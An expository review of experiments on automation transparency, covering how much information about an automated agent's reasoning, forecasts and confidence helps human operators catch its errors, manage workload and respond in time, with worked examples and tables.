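The layout may explain why participants slowed down in this experiment but not in Mercado's. Mercado and colleagues used text, a disc and changes to the vehicle icons on the map. Stowers and colleagues moved most of the information to a separate area below the map, where participants had to read text and sliding scales. None of these experiments compared the two layouts directly, so the amount of information could equally explain the slowdown.

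People may also dislike a display that helps them. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) evaluated a vehicle-management interface based on the SAT model and found that operators performed better when the interface showed uncertainty, although usability appeared to fall. Designers who choose between displays by user preference might therefore reject the more effective one.

### More good advice accepted, but no more errors caught

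The Recommender experiment measures more precisely how people handle wrong advice, because each participant received 25 wrong recommendations with each display. The figures below, from *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, are averages over all 131 participants.

| Measure | Sparse display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
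| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Time for correct decisions | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 57.6 | 61.1 |

The paper's table of overall averages has the two acceptance rates swapped, but the order given here matches the paper's text and more detailed table. Every difference is statistically significant except the one for wrong advice.

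In 100 missions, participants made about 86 or 87 correct decisions with the fuller display, compared with 82 or 83 with the sparse one. Nearly all of the gain came from accepting good advice they would otherwise have rejected. With either display, they accepted about seven of the 25 wrong recommendations. This matches the worked example of d′ and c, where sensitivity improved although the operator caught no more errors.

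This result is surprising because participants could have found every one of those errors by comparing the charts with the map. Many of them probably relied on the Recommender's arithmetic instead of doing all of their own. If they had calculated the answer themselves and then checked the charts, they should have taken longer to decide, but they were one second faster.

Participants could have done the audit and still been this fast, since checking someone else's sum can be quicker than doing it from scratch. But a quick and effective audit should have caught more errors. The rejection rate may have stayed the same because two effects cancelled out: the charts helped participants notice some errors, but participants missed others because they no longer did the calculation. An experiment that recorded how often participants looked back at the map could help test this.

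Participants also differed widely in how many of the agent's errors they caught. Rejection rates had a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, compared with 7 to 9 for acceptance rates. A participant one standard deviation below the average rejection rate caught about half of the errors, while a participant one standard deviation above it caught more than nine in ten. Some participants may have checked the charts thoroughly and others hardly at all.

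The experimenters warn designers that transparency may lead people to over-rely on wrong advice, since participants were more inclined to agree with the agent when the display was fuller. Their results support this warning only weakly, because participants did not accept more wrong advice with the fuller display. They accepted about 75% of recommendations with that display, the same share as were correct, and about 71% or 72% with the sparse one.

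Other experiments with unmanned vehicles give more reason for concern. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes a 2021 experiment in which Bhaskara and others found that greater transparency reduced both sensitivity and the rejection of wrong advice. In a 2023 experiment, Gegoff and others told participants before each block how reliable the advice would be. The fuller display helped participants reject more wrong advice when they expected low reliability, but not when they expected high reliability. People seem able to find mistakes in this kind of display but may not look closely enough unless they expect them.

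Expectations alone are unlikely to explain why Mercado's participants improved so much at rejecting wrong advice and the Recommender's did not. Mercado's participants started lower, at about 55% compared with 72%, so they had more room to improve. They also saw accurate reasons, whereas the Recommender's charts could make a wrong plan look well founded. The second difference matters more for real agents, because an agent that has misread its surroundings will normally give reasons based on the misreading. Mercado's results may therefore be too optimistic for agents that fail in this way.

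### Telling operators how confident the agent is

If people check more closely when they expect errors, an agent could help by indicating which recommendations are most likely to be wrong. The Recommender experiment also tested this. For 67 of the participants, the screen labelled each recommendation "highly confident" or "somewhat confident", which the experimenters explained meant 90% and 60% confidence. The labels were accurate, because 45 of the 50 highly confident recommendations in each block were right, as were 30 of the 50 somewhat confident ones.

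The experimenters hoped that a "somewhat confident" label would prompt participants to examine the charts, where they would see what was wrong. But participants who saw the labels did no better overall on any measure than those who did not, and the fuller display did not help them more.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* compares the two kinds of mission within this group and shows that participants did respond to the confidence labels. They accepted 91% of right advice and rejected 64% of wrong advice when the agent was highly confident, compared with 87% and 74% when it was only somewhat confident. They also took longer over the somewhat confident recommendations, by about half a second with the sparse display and one second with the fuller one, and reported slightly more workload.

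Participants had become more sceptical of the agent, but their sensitivity, or ability to tell good advice from bad, was about the same for both labels. Doubting the agent therefore helped them avoid some errors but also led them to reject some good advice. The charts made little difference on somewhat confident missions, where participants rejected 74% of wrong advice with the sparse display and 75% with the fuller one. They spent longer on these missions than on the others, but the extra time did not help them find the relevant information in the charts.

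Participants also had little room to improve on the agent's recommendations when it was labelled highly confident. Accepting all 50 of those recommendations would have given 45 correct decisions, and participants made about 44. On the 50 missions where the agent was somewhat confident, accepting every recommendation would have given 30 correct decisions, and participants made about 41. Their own judgement therefore helped considerably when the agent was less confident, but slightly lowered their score when it was more confident.

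Operators still have reason to check a confident agent's recommendations. Participants caught about three of the five errors in the highly confident missions, and accepting a single wrong recommendation could matter more than rejecting several good plans. But most of the wrong advice they accepted was labelled somewhat confident, about five recommendations per block compared with about two labelled highly confident, so better checking of the somewhat confident advice would have prevented more errors.

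Earlier studies of confidence information had mixed results. McGuirl and Sarter found in 2006 that pilots who saw an aid's changing confidence were less likely to accept its bad advice about ice on the aircraft. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* suggests that the mixed results may be due to differences in how often low-confidence advice was right. The pilots' aid was right only 25% of the time when its confidence was low, so they could do well by always rejecting low-confidence advice, and some said they did. The Recommender was right 60% of the time when its confidence was low, so its users would have done worse by following the same rule.

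Such labels may also be more useful when people have other work to do. In experiments by Wiczorek and colleagues, people who were busy with a second task benefited from alarms with several levels of likelihood. Someone who has no time to check every recommendation needs to know which to check first. Participants in the Recommender experiment had only one task and up to 25 seconds for each decision, so they may have had little need for that guidance.

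The experiment's design also favored confidence labels, because the experimenters assigned them so that 20 of the 25 wrong recommendations carried the weaker label. A real agent that has missed the rain may be highly confident in the wrong vehicle, and the experimenters warn that confidence information can mislead people in such cases. If accurate labels brought no overall benefit, less accurate ones are unlikely to help in the same task.

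### Information without a recommendation

All of these experiments present the agent's information together with its advice, so they cannot show which of the two people need. The practice missions in the Recommender experiment suggest the advice contributed less than one might expect. Participants chose the right vehicle about 83% of the time in practice, when they had no advice, and about 82% or 83% of the time with advice and the sparse display. They were faster with advice, taking less than 12 seconds instead of about 14, but they had also had more practice by then.

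The comparison is rough because it rests on only 20 practice missions, but its result makes sense if the system is right 75% of the time and a person working alone is right 83% of the time. The Recommender could save such a person effort, but it could improve their accuracy only if they could tell when to follow it. Participants did beat their practice score by three or four percentage points with the fuller display, although some of that gain too could have come from practice.

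Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, designed an experiment to separate the two contributions. Participants again chose the best vehicle for each mission. Different groups received no additional information, a medium amount or a large amount, and the experimenters varied whether participants received a recommendation. Both were sometimes wrong.

This design was chosen because a recommendation may change how people read the accompanying information. Someone who has already seen Plan A may look for reasons to agree with it. Showing only the bars makes people form their own view, which Gegoff and colleagues suggest could give them more control over the decision and make them less inclined to defer to the automation. If the information worked as well alone, a designer could leave out the recommendation.

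Removing the recommendation would still leave some risk. In the invented mission, a chart that omits the rain makes the blue vehicle look faster even without the words "Plan A" beside it, so a participant could copy the agent's mistake without accepting any advice. But the participant might be more likely to consult the map if nothing on the screen presented blue as the answer.

### Letting operators choose how much to see

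People who ask for information might read it more carefully than people who have it on the screen all the time. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues tested this idea in two studies of the vehicle task (*Adaptable Automation Transparency*, 2025). Each participant used the sparse display, the fuller display, and a version that let them choose between the two. The experimenters also varied the risk attached to the decisions.

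When participants could choose, they selected the fuller display on 41% of missions. They were more likely to select it when a mission seemed difficult, but risk made no difference. They appear to have used the charts more to help with hard calculations than to avoid serious mistakes.

This is a sensible way to save effort, but it makes the agent's errors harder to find. The Recommender can miss the rain even on a mission that seems easy, such as one with weightings of 80%, 10% and 10%. Only the charts show that the symbol is missing, so a participant who leaves them closed loses the most direct sign of the error. They can still notice it by doing the calculation themselves, but they may see no need to check the agent's answer when the mission seems easy.

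Choosing the display did not make participants more accurate. This was a weak test of the idea, because the fuller display did not improve accuracy in these two studies even when participants had it all the time. Choosing when to see the charts could therefore help only by changing how closely participants read them, and there was no sign that it did. Participants decided faster with the fuller display always on the screen than with only the sparse one, which again suggests that the charts saved them some calculation.

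The absence of an accuracy gain conflicts with the 2024 Recommender experiment, so Tatasciore and colleagues also analysed all their data from this task together. Overall, people with a permanently fuller display used the advice more accurately, decided faster, reported less workload and had more trust. The combined analysis is better evidence than either result alone, because a single study can miss an improvement as small as the one in the 2024 experiment, which was about four more correct decisions in 100.

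People could have been more accurate in the combined data by accepting more good advice, without catching more errors. The analysis also covers one research group's experiments with a single task, in which participants only accept or reject a recommendation.

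## Supervising an agent at work, and the evidence pooled across tasks

In the vehicle-assignment task, participants know it is time to decide when a new recommendation appears. Operators supervising an agent at work get no such signal. While the agent starts up a power plant or a robot crosses a town, they have to notice when something is wrong, work out whether the agent is already dealing with it, and decide whether to step in.

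The operator also has to watch both the process, such as the pressures and temperatures in a plant, and the agent that controls it. A pump may fail while the agent responds correctly, or the agent may act on a faulty sensor while the pumps work. A display about the agent should help with the second problem, but the operator cannot watch the process while reading the display.

Performance is also harder to score. Experimenters usually stage faults and record whether operators notice them, how quickly they respond and whether the plant or mission reaches its goal. But an operator who does nothing may have missed the fault, or may have seen it and judged that the agent was handling it.

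The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when the person expected to step in cannot see what the automation is doing. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, explain that the aircraft's new engines made it easier for pilots to climb too steeply and risk a stall. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor reported too steep an angle. Boeing assumed the software would work reliably in the background, so it left MCAS out of the flight manual and gave pilots no way to see when it was active. In two fatal accidents, a faulty sensor made MCAS push the nose down when it should not have, and the pilots tried to counter it without being able to understand the system.

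Skraaning and colleagues do not conclude that operators should see everything. For example, they see little reason to show drivers how electronic stability control works, and that system silently corrects a loss of grip and saves thousands of lives a year. One difference with MCAS is that Boeing's design relied on pilots to correct it if it failed, by adjusting the aircraft's stabiliser themselves, whereas a driver has no comparable job when stability control acts.

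Operators' need for information also varies over time. In *Understanding automation transparency and its adaptive design implications in safety–critical systems*, Saghafian, Vatn and colleagues (2025) describe how workload rises suddenly when something unexpected happens and the operator cannot understand the automation's behaviour. A display that helps only at such moments could seem useless in an experiment that averages results over long quiet periods.

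### Watching a robotic squad member

In the simplest kind of supervision, the operator watches the agent but cannot intervene. Selkowitz and others (2017) studied this with the Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated robot that carries supplies for soldiers on foot. The robot weighs competing goals, such as completing the mission and saving resources for later, then chooses an action, such as taking cover or going around an obstacle.

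Participants watched a virtual environment for threats while monitoring the robot on its display. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, each participant used four versions of the display. The first showed the robot's surroundings, resources and goal, as well as its estimate of what its human teammates were doing. The second added the main reason for its actions, and the third added its forecasts. The fourth marked uncertain information with a halo around the icon.

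The experimenters tested awareness with questions like those in SAGAT. Participants understood the robot's reasons better when the display included forecasts than when it showed nothing beyond the robot's motive. They also predicted the robot's future state better with forecasts than with either of the simpler displays. The display version did not affect how well they perceived the robot's current state, and adding uncertainty markings brought no further benefit.

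Forecasts helped people understand the robot's reasons, perhaps because a forecast can clarify a motive. For example, an icon showing that the robot's priority is time is easier to interpret beside a red box showing a predicted loss of time.

The improvement in prediction is less surprising, because the fuller displays included the robot's own predictions. Participants who remembered these could answer questions about the future without working anything out. This is useful when the robot is right, but an operator who has to catch a wrong prediction needs an independent idea of what will happen.

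Participants trusted the robot most when the display included forecasts without uncertainty. Their trust was significantly higher than with the two simpler displays, and adding uncertainty lowered it slightly but not significantly. They reported no difference in workload. However, according to van de Merwe and colleagues, eye tracking in the squad-member research found longer fixations with fuller displays, so the extra symbols probably took some attention.

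These effects were modest. The differences between displays accounted for about 6% of the variation in understanding and prediction, and about 10% of the variation in trust. Skraaning and colleagues consider the awareness effects weak and do not think the experiments on the SAT model, taken together, are enough to validate it.

Wright and others (2020) later tested whether people benefit from a deeper explanation of the same robot. The fuller display showed the factors behind the surface information, but it did not improve awareness. Van de Merwe and colleagues found only one monitoring experiment that measured awareness, workload and performance together, and transparency affected none of the three.

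Participants in the squad-member experiments could not intervene, so the results cannot show whether someone who understands the robot better would stop it sooner when it goes wrong.

### When the operator can step in

Participants had more to do in two experiments with unmanned aircraft, where they monitored several aircraft, steered them away from hazards by hand and marked items of interest in a search area. Some displays showed each aircraft's past, present and projected path. Others let an aircraft send a message about what it could still do, such as a request for the operator to control its altitude and speed while it followed the flight path.

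Van de Merwe and colleagues report that this information improved awareness and reduced workload, with some evidence that participants also began evasive manoeuvres sooner and found more items. The message may have been especially helpful because it identified the part of the job operators had to take over.

A fuller explanation is less useful if people can already guess what it adds. Guznov and colleagues (2020) had participants supervise a simple robot on a track and put it back whenever it strayed. In the plainer version, the robot reported an obstacle on one side and said it was turning the other way. The fuller version added that the turn was meant to avoid a collision. This did not improve participants' awareness, probably because most of them would have assumed it anyway.

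### Nuclear operators and a plant-wide agent

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, report three experiments with more realistic work and more experienced participants. Licensed nuclear operators ran a simulated plant with different kinds of automation and different amounts of information about that automation.

The first two experiments covered automation of single components, while operators still ran the plant and responded to faults. The more transparent displays showed automatic activity next to the relevant component, with separate screens for examining controllers and programs in detail. Operators also received spoken and visual messages about what the automation was doing.

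According to van de Merwe and colleagues, operators with this information responded faster to minor and major faults, detected more abnormal changes in the plant and achieved more of their goals, such as completing the steps of a start-up. The operators also rated their tasks as less complex.

Situation awareness improved only in the second experiment, when spoken messages explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed. This suggests that explaining the reasons helps, but awareness was self-rated using SART, so the faster responses and better detection are stronger evidence.

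In the third experiment, an agent started up the whole plant from cold. Operators monitored it and intervened if it was interrupted. Without the transparent displays, they had to infer what was happening from readings such as pressures and temperatures. The transparent condition kept these readings and added two displays, which showed the current part of the sequence, any alerts, and the agent's past and upcoming actions.

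The extra displays made no difference to operators' awareness, workload, achievement of goals or ratings of their own performance. Operators who had the displays made fewer checks of system information, which might be a sign of efficiency if the displays had already answered their questions, but they also detected fewer abnormal changes in the plant.

Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators may have lacked the capacity to monitor the plant and the agent at once, and that the separate displays may have drawn their attention away from the plant. Skraaning and colleagues cite this work as evidence that transparency can overload operators and distract them from their core tasks. Distraction fits the results better than overload, because operators did not report more workload, and someone looking at the wrong screen can miss an alarm without feeling busier.

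The content of the displays may also have contributed. They recorded the agent's actions in detail but did not explain why it acted or whether its actions had worked. Operators who could see the agent moving through its sequence may also have felt less need to check the plant and relied on the agent's account of its own work, as participants in the Recommender experiment may have relied on its charts.

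The three experiments cannot separate these explanations because the third differed from the first two in its automation, the operator's role and the layout of the displays. An experiment could help by comparing two layouts of the same information about the plant-wide agent, one beside the relevant components and one on separate screens. If operators still missed events when the information was beside the components, the separate screens could not be the whole explanation.

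### Pilots and automation that takes over tasks

In adaptive automation, the division of work changes with the operator's workload, so the operator has to keep track of who is doing what. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (2026), tested how transparency affects this in a study for the US Army with 24 qualified Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours.

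The aviators did four tasks at once on a computer. They responded to warning lights, set radio frequencies, kept a moving circle on a target and balanced the fuel in two tanks. A model estimated their workload from the demands of these tasks. The system chose a task to automate when the estimate rose above an upper limit, and chose one to return to the aviator when the estimate fell below a lower limit. The automation was imperfect, with a target score of 85% on the tracking task and 80% on the others.

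Each participant completed four ten-minute blocks. Two of them used the transparent display, which had an extra panel showing the estimated workload and the limits that would trigger a change. The opaque display had only a switch for each task. The handover was either voluntary, where the system suggested a change that the pilot could accept or ignore, or forced, where the system made the change itself.

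Vogl and colleagues conclude that the transparent display increased workload and made pilots worse at understanding and predicting the situation. They recommend opaque displays with voluntary handovers as the default. But several averages in their report are in the opposite direction from their conclusions. The table below gives these averages, with signs reversed where necessary so that higher performance scores are better.

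| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Radio score | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Understanding (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Prediction (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Self-rated workload (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |

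According to these figures, pilots multitasked more efficiently, did better on the warning lights and scored about twice as high on prediction with the transparent display. They did better with the opaque display only on understanding, and their self-rated workload hardly differed between the two. Either the table or the written interpretation must be wrong, so the study is not a good reason to hide information from pilots.

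The statistical method may have contributed to the confusion. Vogl and colleagues combined ten measures of workload into a smaller set of components before comparing the displays. Comparing components can show that two displays differ, but the direction of each component is arbitrary, so researchers have to check the original measures to see which display was better. Of the ten measures, only multitasking efficiency and the warning-light score differed significantly between displays, and in the table both favour the transparent one.

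The results for handovers are more consistent. With voluntary handovers, pilots understood the situation better whichever display they had, and they did better on the radio task. One question used to measure understanding was which tasks had been automated in the previous period, which is easier to answer for a pilot who has operated the switches. The benefit may come partly from pilots remembering their own actions. That memory is still useful, because a pilot needs to know which tasks are automated.

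Pilots also spent less time looking at the fuel task while it was automated when they had chosen to hand it over. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as a sign of greater trust, although ratings on the trust questionnaire did not differ significantly. Pilots who had just chosen to hand over the task may have looked less because they already knew its condition, whereas those who lost control of it without warning had to check.

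The transparent panel also let pilots adjust how the automation made its decisions, so any effect of the panel could come from seeing the limits or from being able to change them. Vogl and colleagues suggest offering transparency on demand as a compromise, but Tatasciore and colleagues found that choosing when to see the fuller display did not make people more accurate in the vehicle task.

*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, by Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, gives clearer support for transparency. In the experiment, 34 ships' navigators interpreted information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. More transparency improved their awareness without increasing their workload, although they took longer to understand the situation when the display showed the system's reasoning. The experiment tested how well they could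 interpret a situation presented to them, which is easier than noticing a problem during a long watch.

### A systematic review of 17 experiments

To see whether transparency helps across such different jobs, van de Merwe and colleagues searched three databases for peer-reviewed experiments published between January 2000 and January 2021. The search returned 1,714 results, including 139 duplicates. The reviewers screened the remaining titles and abstracts, read 59 papers in full and kept 17, the oldest from 2014. Each compared different degrees of transparency in a safety-critical setting and measured awareness, workload or performance.

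The review sorts the experiments by the operator's job, which is more informative than a single overall verdict.

| Operator's job | Papers | Awareness | Workload | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to proposals | 6 | Measured once, with mixed results | No change | Usually better decisions; mixed response times |
| Supervise and intervene | 5 | Better or unchanged | Mostly lower; higher in one paper | Mostly better, except with the plant-wide agent |
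| Monitor only | 6 | Some improvement, often no change | Mixed | Rarely measured |

Van de Merwe and colleagues conclude that transparency is promising for the first two jobs, mostly without added workload. The evidence for monitoring is much weaker, partly because experimenters have little performance to measure when participants only watch. But the monitoring experiments resemble the work of a person who supervises a very capable agent and may have nothing to do for most of a shift.

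Twelve of the 17 papers used people who were not experts in the work, typically students or members of the local community. Four used people with relevant experience, but two of those studied car drivers. Only the nuclear operators and a group of airline pilots were professionals from a specialised field. The benefits may therefore differ for people who already know how the automation works. Samples ranged from 10 to 176 participants, so some results are also imprecise.

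Some papers reported effect sizes and confidence intervals while others gave hardly any statistics, so the reviewers could not pool the results statistically. Instead, they compared which papers found an improvement, a decline or no effect. This method makes small experiments look too negative, because an experiment with few participants can easily miss a real benefit and be counted as "no effect". The reviewers also left out technical reports and other work that was not peer reviewed, which may be more likely to include disappointing results. Leaving out this work could make the overall picture look too positive, and nobody can tell from the 17 papers which problem matters more.

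### Why pooled analyses disagree

A meta-analysis avoids some of these problems by estimating the size of the effect in each experiment and calculating a weighted average. In two such analyses from 2023, Sargent and others found benefits from transparency, while Rajabiyazdi could not conclude that it improves task performance on average. These results conflict less than they may seem to, because Rajabiyazdi did not show that there is no average benefit.

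Much can depend on the analyst's choices, as an invented example shows. Suppose five experiments find that transparency changes performance by 0.7, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.4 standard deviations, each with a standard error of 0.2. The average is an improvement of 0.26.

| Analysis | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All five, assuming one true effect | 0.26 | 0.08 to 0.44 |
| All five, allowing true effects to differ | 0.26 | −0.13 to 0.65 |
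| Without the last, allowing true effects to differ | 0.43 | 0.16 to 0.69 |

The first analyst would report a benefit, but the second, using the same data, could not rule out zero effect. The second analyst's assumption is more realistic for research on transparency, because a chart of a vehicle's fuel use and a log of a plant-wide agent's actions are unlikely to have the same effect. The third analyst would also report a benefit, after leaving out the one experiment in which transparency did harm. Leaving it out might be reasonable if it concerned a different kind of job, but doing so changes the question being studied.

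The choice of outcome matters just as much. Transparency can help people decide more accurately but more slowly, as it apparently did in Stowers and colleagues' experiment, so whether it appears to succeed depends on whether an analysis measures accuracy or response time. Measuring awareness or trust may also reveal benefits that do not appear in task performance. For example, the squad-member display improved understanding and trust, but participants had no opportunity to use that understanding to correct the robot.

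Skraaning and colleagues also point out that displays based on the SAT model vary in content. An average across these displays does not describe the effect of any single one. Knowing which information helps in which job is more useful to a designer than knowing whether the overall average is above zero.

### More information, or better information?

That question is hard to answer from the 17 experiments in van de Merwe and colleagues' review. In all of them, each more transparent display kept the information on the simpler one and added more, so the kind and amount of information changed together.

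In the squad-member experiment, the display with forecasts also showed the robot's state and main motive. Participants may have done better with it because forecasts are especially useful, because the forecasts clarified the motive, or because any relevant addition would have helped. Adding uncertainty information had no effect, but it was always added last, to an already full display, so it might still be useful on a simpler one.

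An experimenter could separate these possibilities by adding reasons, forecasts and uncertainty to the same basic information in every combination, from none of them to all three, which would require eight displays. This would show what each addition contributes by itself and whether, for example, forecasts help more when people can also see the reasons. A smaller study could compare three displays that each add only one kind of information, with about the same amount to read. It could not show how the additions work together, but if one display did better, it would be hard to attribute that to the amount of information on the screen.

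## Response time and workload: when extra information costs and when it saves

Extra information about an agent takes time to read, but it can save time if it spares the operator from calculating, searching the map or remembering something. In 2014, Helldin and others found that people classified more accurately and trusted the automation more when it was more transparent, but they also took longer and reported a higher workload. In the Recommender experiment, by contrast, participants decided faster and reported a lower workload with the fuller display.

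The same display can speed up some operators and slow down others, depending on what they would have done without it. Suppose, for illustration, that the Recommender's charts take 3 seconds to read and working out the vehicles' scores by hand takes 7 seconds. An operator who relies on the charts instead of working out the scores saves 4 seconds. An operator who would have accepted Plan A unchecked, but now reads the charts first, loses 3 seconds. An operator who works out the scores and then compares them with the charts also loses 3 seconds, but is the most likely to notice an error.

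With extra information, operators may respond faster because they have stopped calculating, or more slowly because they have started to check. Response times are therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the operators would have done with the plainer display.

### Finished calculations and raw evidence

Displays seem to save the most effort when they do work the operator would otherwise have to do. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload* with 22 students and two kinds of agent. One recommended unmanned vehicles and the other kept a vessel on its path. Both versions of the display showed the formulas for the vehicle scores, but only the fuller version showed the calculation. For the vessel, both versions pointed out abnormal readings, and the fuller one also analysed them to help with diagnosis.

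With the fuller displays, average workload on the NASA-TLX fell from about 42 to 36, and accuracy rose from about 75% to 82%. In a separate experiment with 12 students, Xu and colleagues found that monitoring two agents at once rather than one raised workload from about 40 to 48, even though the number of tasks stayed the same. Showing the reasoning therefore reduced workload by roughly two-thirds of the amount that a second agent added, but the samples are so small that this is only a rough comparison.

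In the vehicle experiment by Gegoff and colleagues that separated information from advice, half of the missions had no recommendation. Additional information still led to faster decisions and lower workload overall. This helps to rule out the explanation that people decide faster simply because they accept a well-presented recommendation more quickly, and suggests that the charts replaced some of the participants' own calculations. The additional information improved accuracy significantly only when a recommendation came with it.

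A display can also replace a check the operator would otherwise make. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), participants could verify the agent's advice with a calculator, but at a cost. When the display was more transparent, they used the calculator less and no longer took extra time over high-risk decisions, but their decisions were no more accurate. Skipping the check is a real saving only if the display is as trustworthy as the calculator.

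Graphics can also slow operators down. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020), a robot recommended what armour to wear before entering a building. In its most transparent version, the robot also showed seven thermal images from inside. People made better decisions with the images but took longer, because they had to check them for gunmen themselves. Unlike a bar chart of finished scores, which reduces the operator's work, a set of images adds a task, even if it is a worthwhile one.

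Layout may also affect response time, and could explain why Stowers and colleagues' participants slowed down while Mercado and colleagues' did not. Having to read everything can also slow operators down. Tatasciore and colleagues describe a vehicle experiment in which some participants requested information when they wanted it and others had to step through all of it in a fixed order. Those who could choose requested it on 68% of missions. They decided faster than the others and were about as accurate.

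Real displays may slow operators more than these experiments suggest. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that extra information can clutter an operational display or take time to load. They left both problems out of their study because people in a pilot study had already been reluctant to select the fuller display.

Operators can also receive some information before the task, when reading it doesn't delay decisions. Before a ship collision-avoidance task, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025, *Transparent systems, opaque results*) told participants which features of the situation the agent used. Participants then followed its advice more often and performed better. This supports Lyons's suggestion that training can cover an agent's general method.

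### Busy operators, short deadlines and individual differences

The vehicle-assignment experiments have not found that transparency is especially useful to operators who are busy or short of time, although it should be if it saves work.

In a 2023 experiment, Tatasciore and others gave participants a second task to do without automation. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the fuller display helped participants tell good advice from bad, mainly because they accepted more of the good advice. It did not change decision time or workload, and it did not offset the accuracy that participants lost because of the second task.

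Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision. The 12-second limit was tight, since correct decisions in the Recommender experiment took 11 or 12 seconds on average. It made participants less accurate and raised their workload. The fuller display improved accuracy but did not reduce the harm from the shorter limit.

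These two findings are compatible. Suppose the fuller display raises accuracy from 80% to 84% with a 25-second limit, and from 74% to 78% with a 12-second limit. The display adds four percentage points under either limit, but the shorter limit lowers accuracy by six with either display. A designer could reasonably add the charts, but should not expect them to make up for a deadline that is too short. People in a hurry may look only at which bar is shorter, without comparing the chart with the map.

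People also differ in how well they can use the information. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) examines attention control, the ability to focus on what matters for a task and ignore distractions. Participants with better attention control used the agent's advice more accurately when the display was more transparent, but those with poorer attention control did not benefit.

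Average results can therefore improve even when the display does not help some operators. The experimenters suggest that the result could matter for selecting and training operators as well as for design. A designer might first try a simpler display, because the people who gained nothing from the charts might have been able to use a shorter version of the same information.

### When more detail stops helping

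In the Virginia Tech dissertation *Transparency, trust, and level of detail in user interface design*, Wang (2023) varied the amount of detail in a simulated search for a person lost in the wilderness. Agents predicted where the person might have gone and planned the paths of search drones. Participants then decided which areas to search, planned drone paths and looked for objects.

In the first study, participants rated the agents as more transparent as the display gave more detail, but their ratings fell for the most detailed display. Wang calls this fall a "transparency paradox" because disclosing more made people feel they understood less. Trust rose quickly once the display gave some information, then levelled off.

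The most detailed display produced the most accurate decisions, but it was the slowest to use and its workload was intermediate. A designer who went by the transparency ratings would reject it, yet it might be the best choice for a search team with time to think. A less detailed display could be better for a team that has to redirect a drone within seconds.

The fall in ratings did not recur in Wang's second study, where participants rated the most detailed of three fixed displays as the most transparent. The best amount of detail therefore probably depends on the displays and tasks, so a designer cannot simply choose the middle level.

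### What a check is worth

Even a helpful display may not be worth reading every time. Suppose reading an agent's reasons takes 4 seconds per mission and exposes a fifth of its errors. Over 100 missions, the operator spends 400 seconds reading, no matter how often the agent is wrong.

| Agent errors per 100 missions | Errors exposed | Reading time per error exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 80 seconds |
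| 5 | 1 | 400 seconds |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 20,000 seconds, or about 5.6 hours |

Reading the extra information takes the same effort with both agents but brings only a fifth of the benefit with the second, so an operator who moves from the first to the second may reasonably stop reading it. Whether they should depends on how much harm an error does. If sending the wrong vehicle wastes three minutes, reading saves 900 seconds over 100 missions with the first agent, which is more than the 400 seconds it takes. With the second agent it saves only 180 seconds, so the operator would do better to accept the advice without reading the extra information. If an error wastes ten minutes, reading is worthwhile with both agents.

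Operators can easily misjudge this trade-off, because they notice the 4 seconds on every mission but benefit noticeably from reading the second agent's reasons only about once in 100 missions. They also may not bear the consequences of the errors they miss.

Participants in an experiment by Loft and colleagues checked advice more often when the decision carried more risk, which is some evidence that people respond to the stakes. However, risk did not affect how often Tatasciore and colleagues' participants chose the fuller display, perhaps because a chart is less obviously a tool for checking than a calculator.

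A designer can reduce the time an operator spends reading for each error exposed. With the agent that makes 5 errors, cutting the reading time to one second per mission would reduce this figure from 400 to 100 seconds. So would presenting the reasons clearly enough to expose four-fifths of the errors instead of one-fifth, or directing the operator to read the reasons for only the 20 missions that contain four of the five errors. The last approach depends on the agent identifying when it is likely to be wrong, and on the operator then reading more carefully, which the Recommender's confidence labels did not achieve.

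### Calculating how much to show

Designers usually choose the amount of information by judgement and then test the result. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, propose calculating it. Their method, the information bottleneck, compresses detailed information while keeping what is useful for predicting something else. If X is the full detail, Y is what the operator needs to predict and Z is the simplified version on the screen, the method looks for the Z that maximises

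I(Y;Z) − βI(X;Z)

The informativeness of Z, I(Y;Z), is the number of bits of information it carries about Y, and its complexity, I(X;Z), is the number it carries about X. A larger β penalises complexity more heavily and so produces a simpler display.

Suppose a map has eight zones with danger scores of 1, 1, 2, 2, 7, 7, 8 and 8, and a drone is equally likely to enter any of them. The operator sees only coloured groups of zones and predicts the average score of the group the drone enters.

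| Grouping on the map | Complexity | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| All zones together | 0 bits | 9.25 |
| Low danger and high danger | 1 bit | 0.25 |
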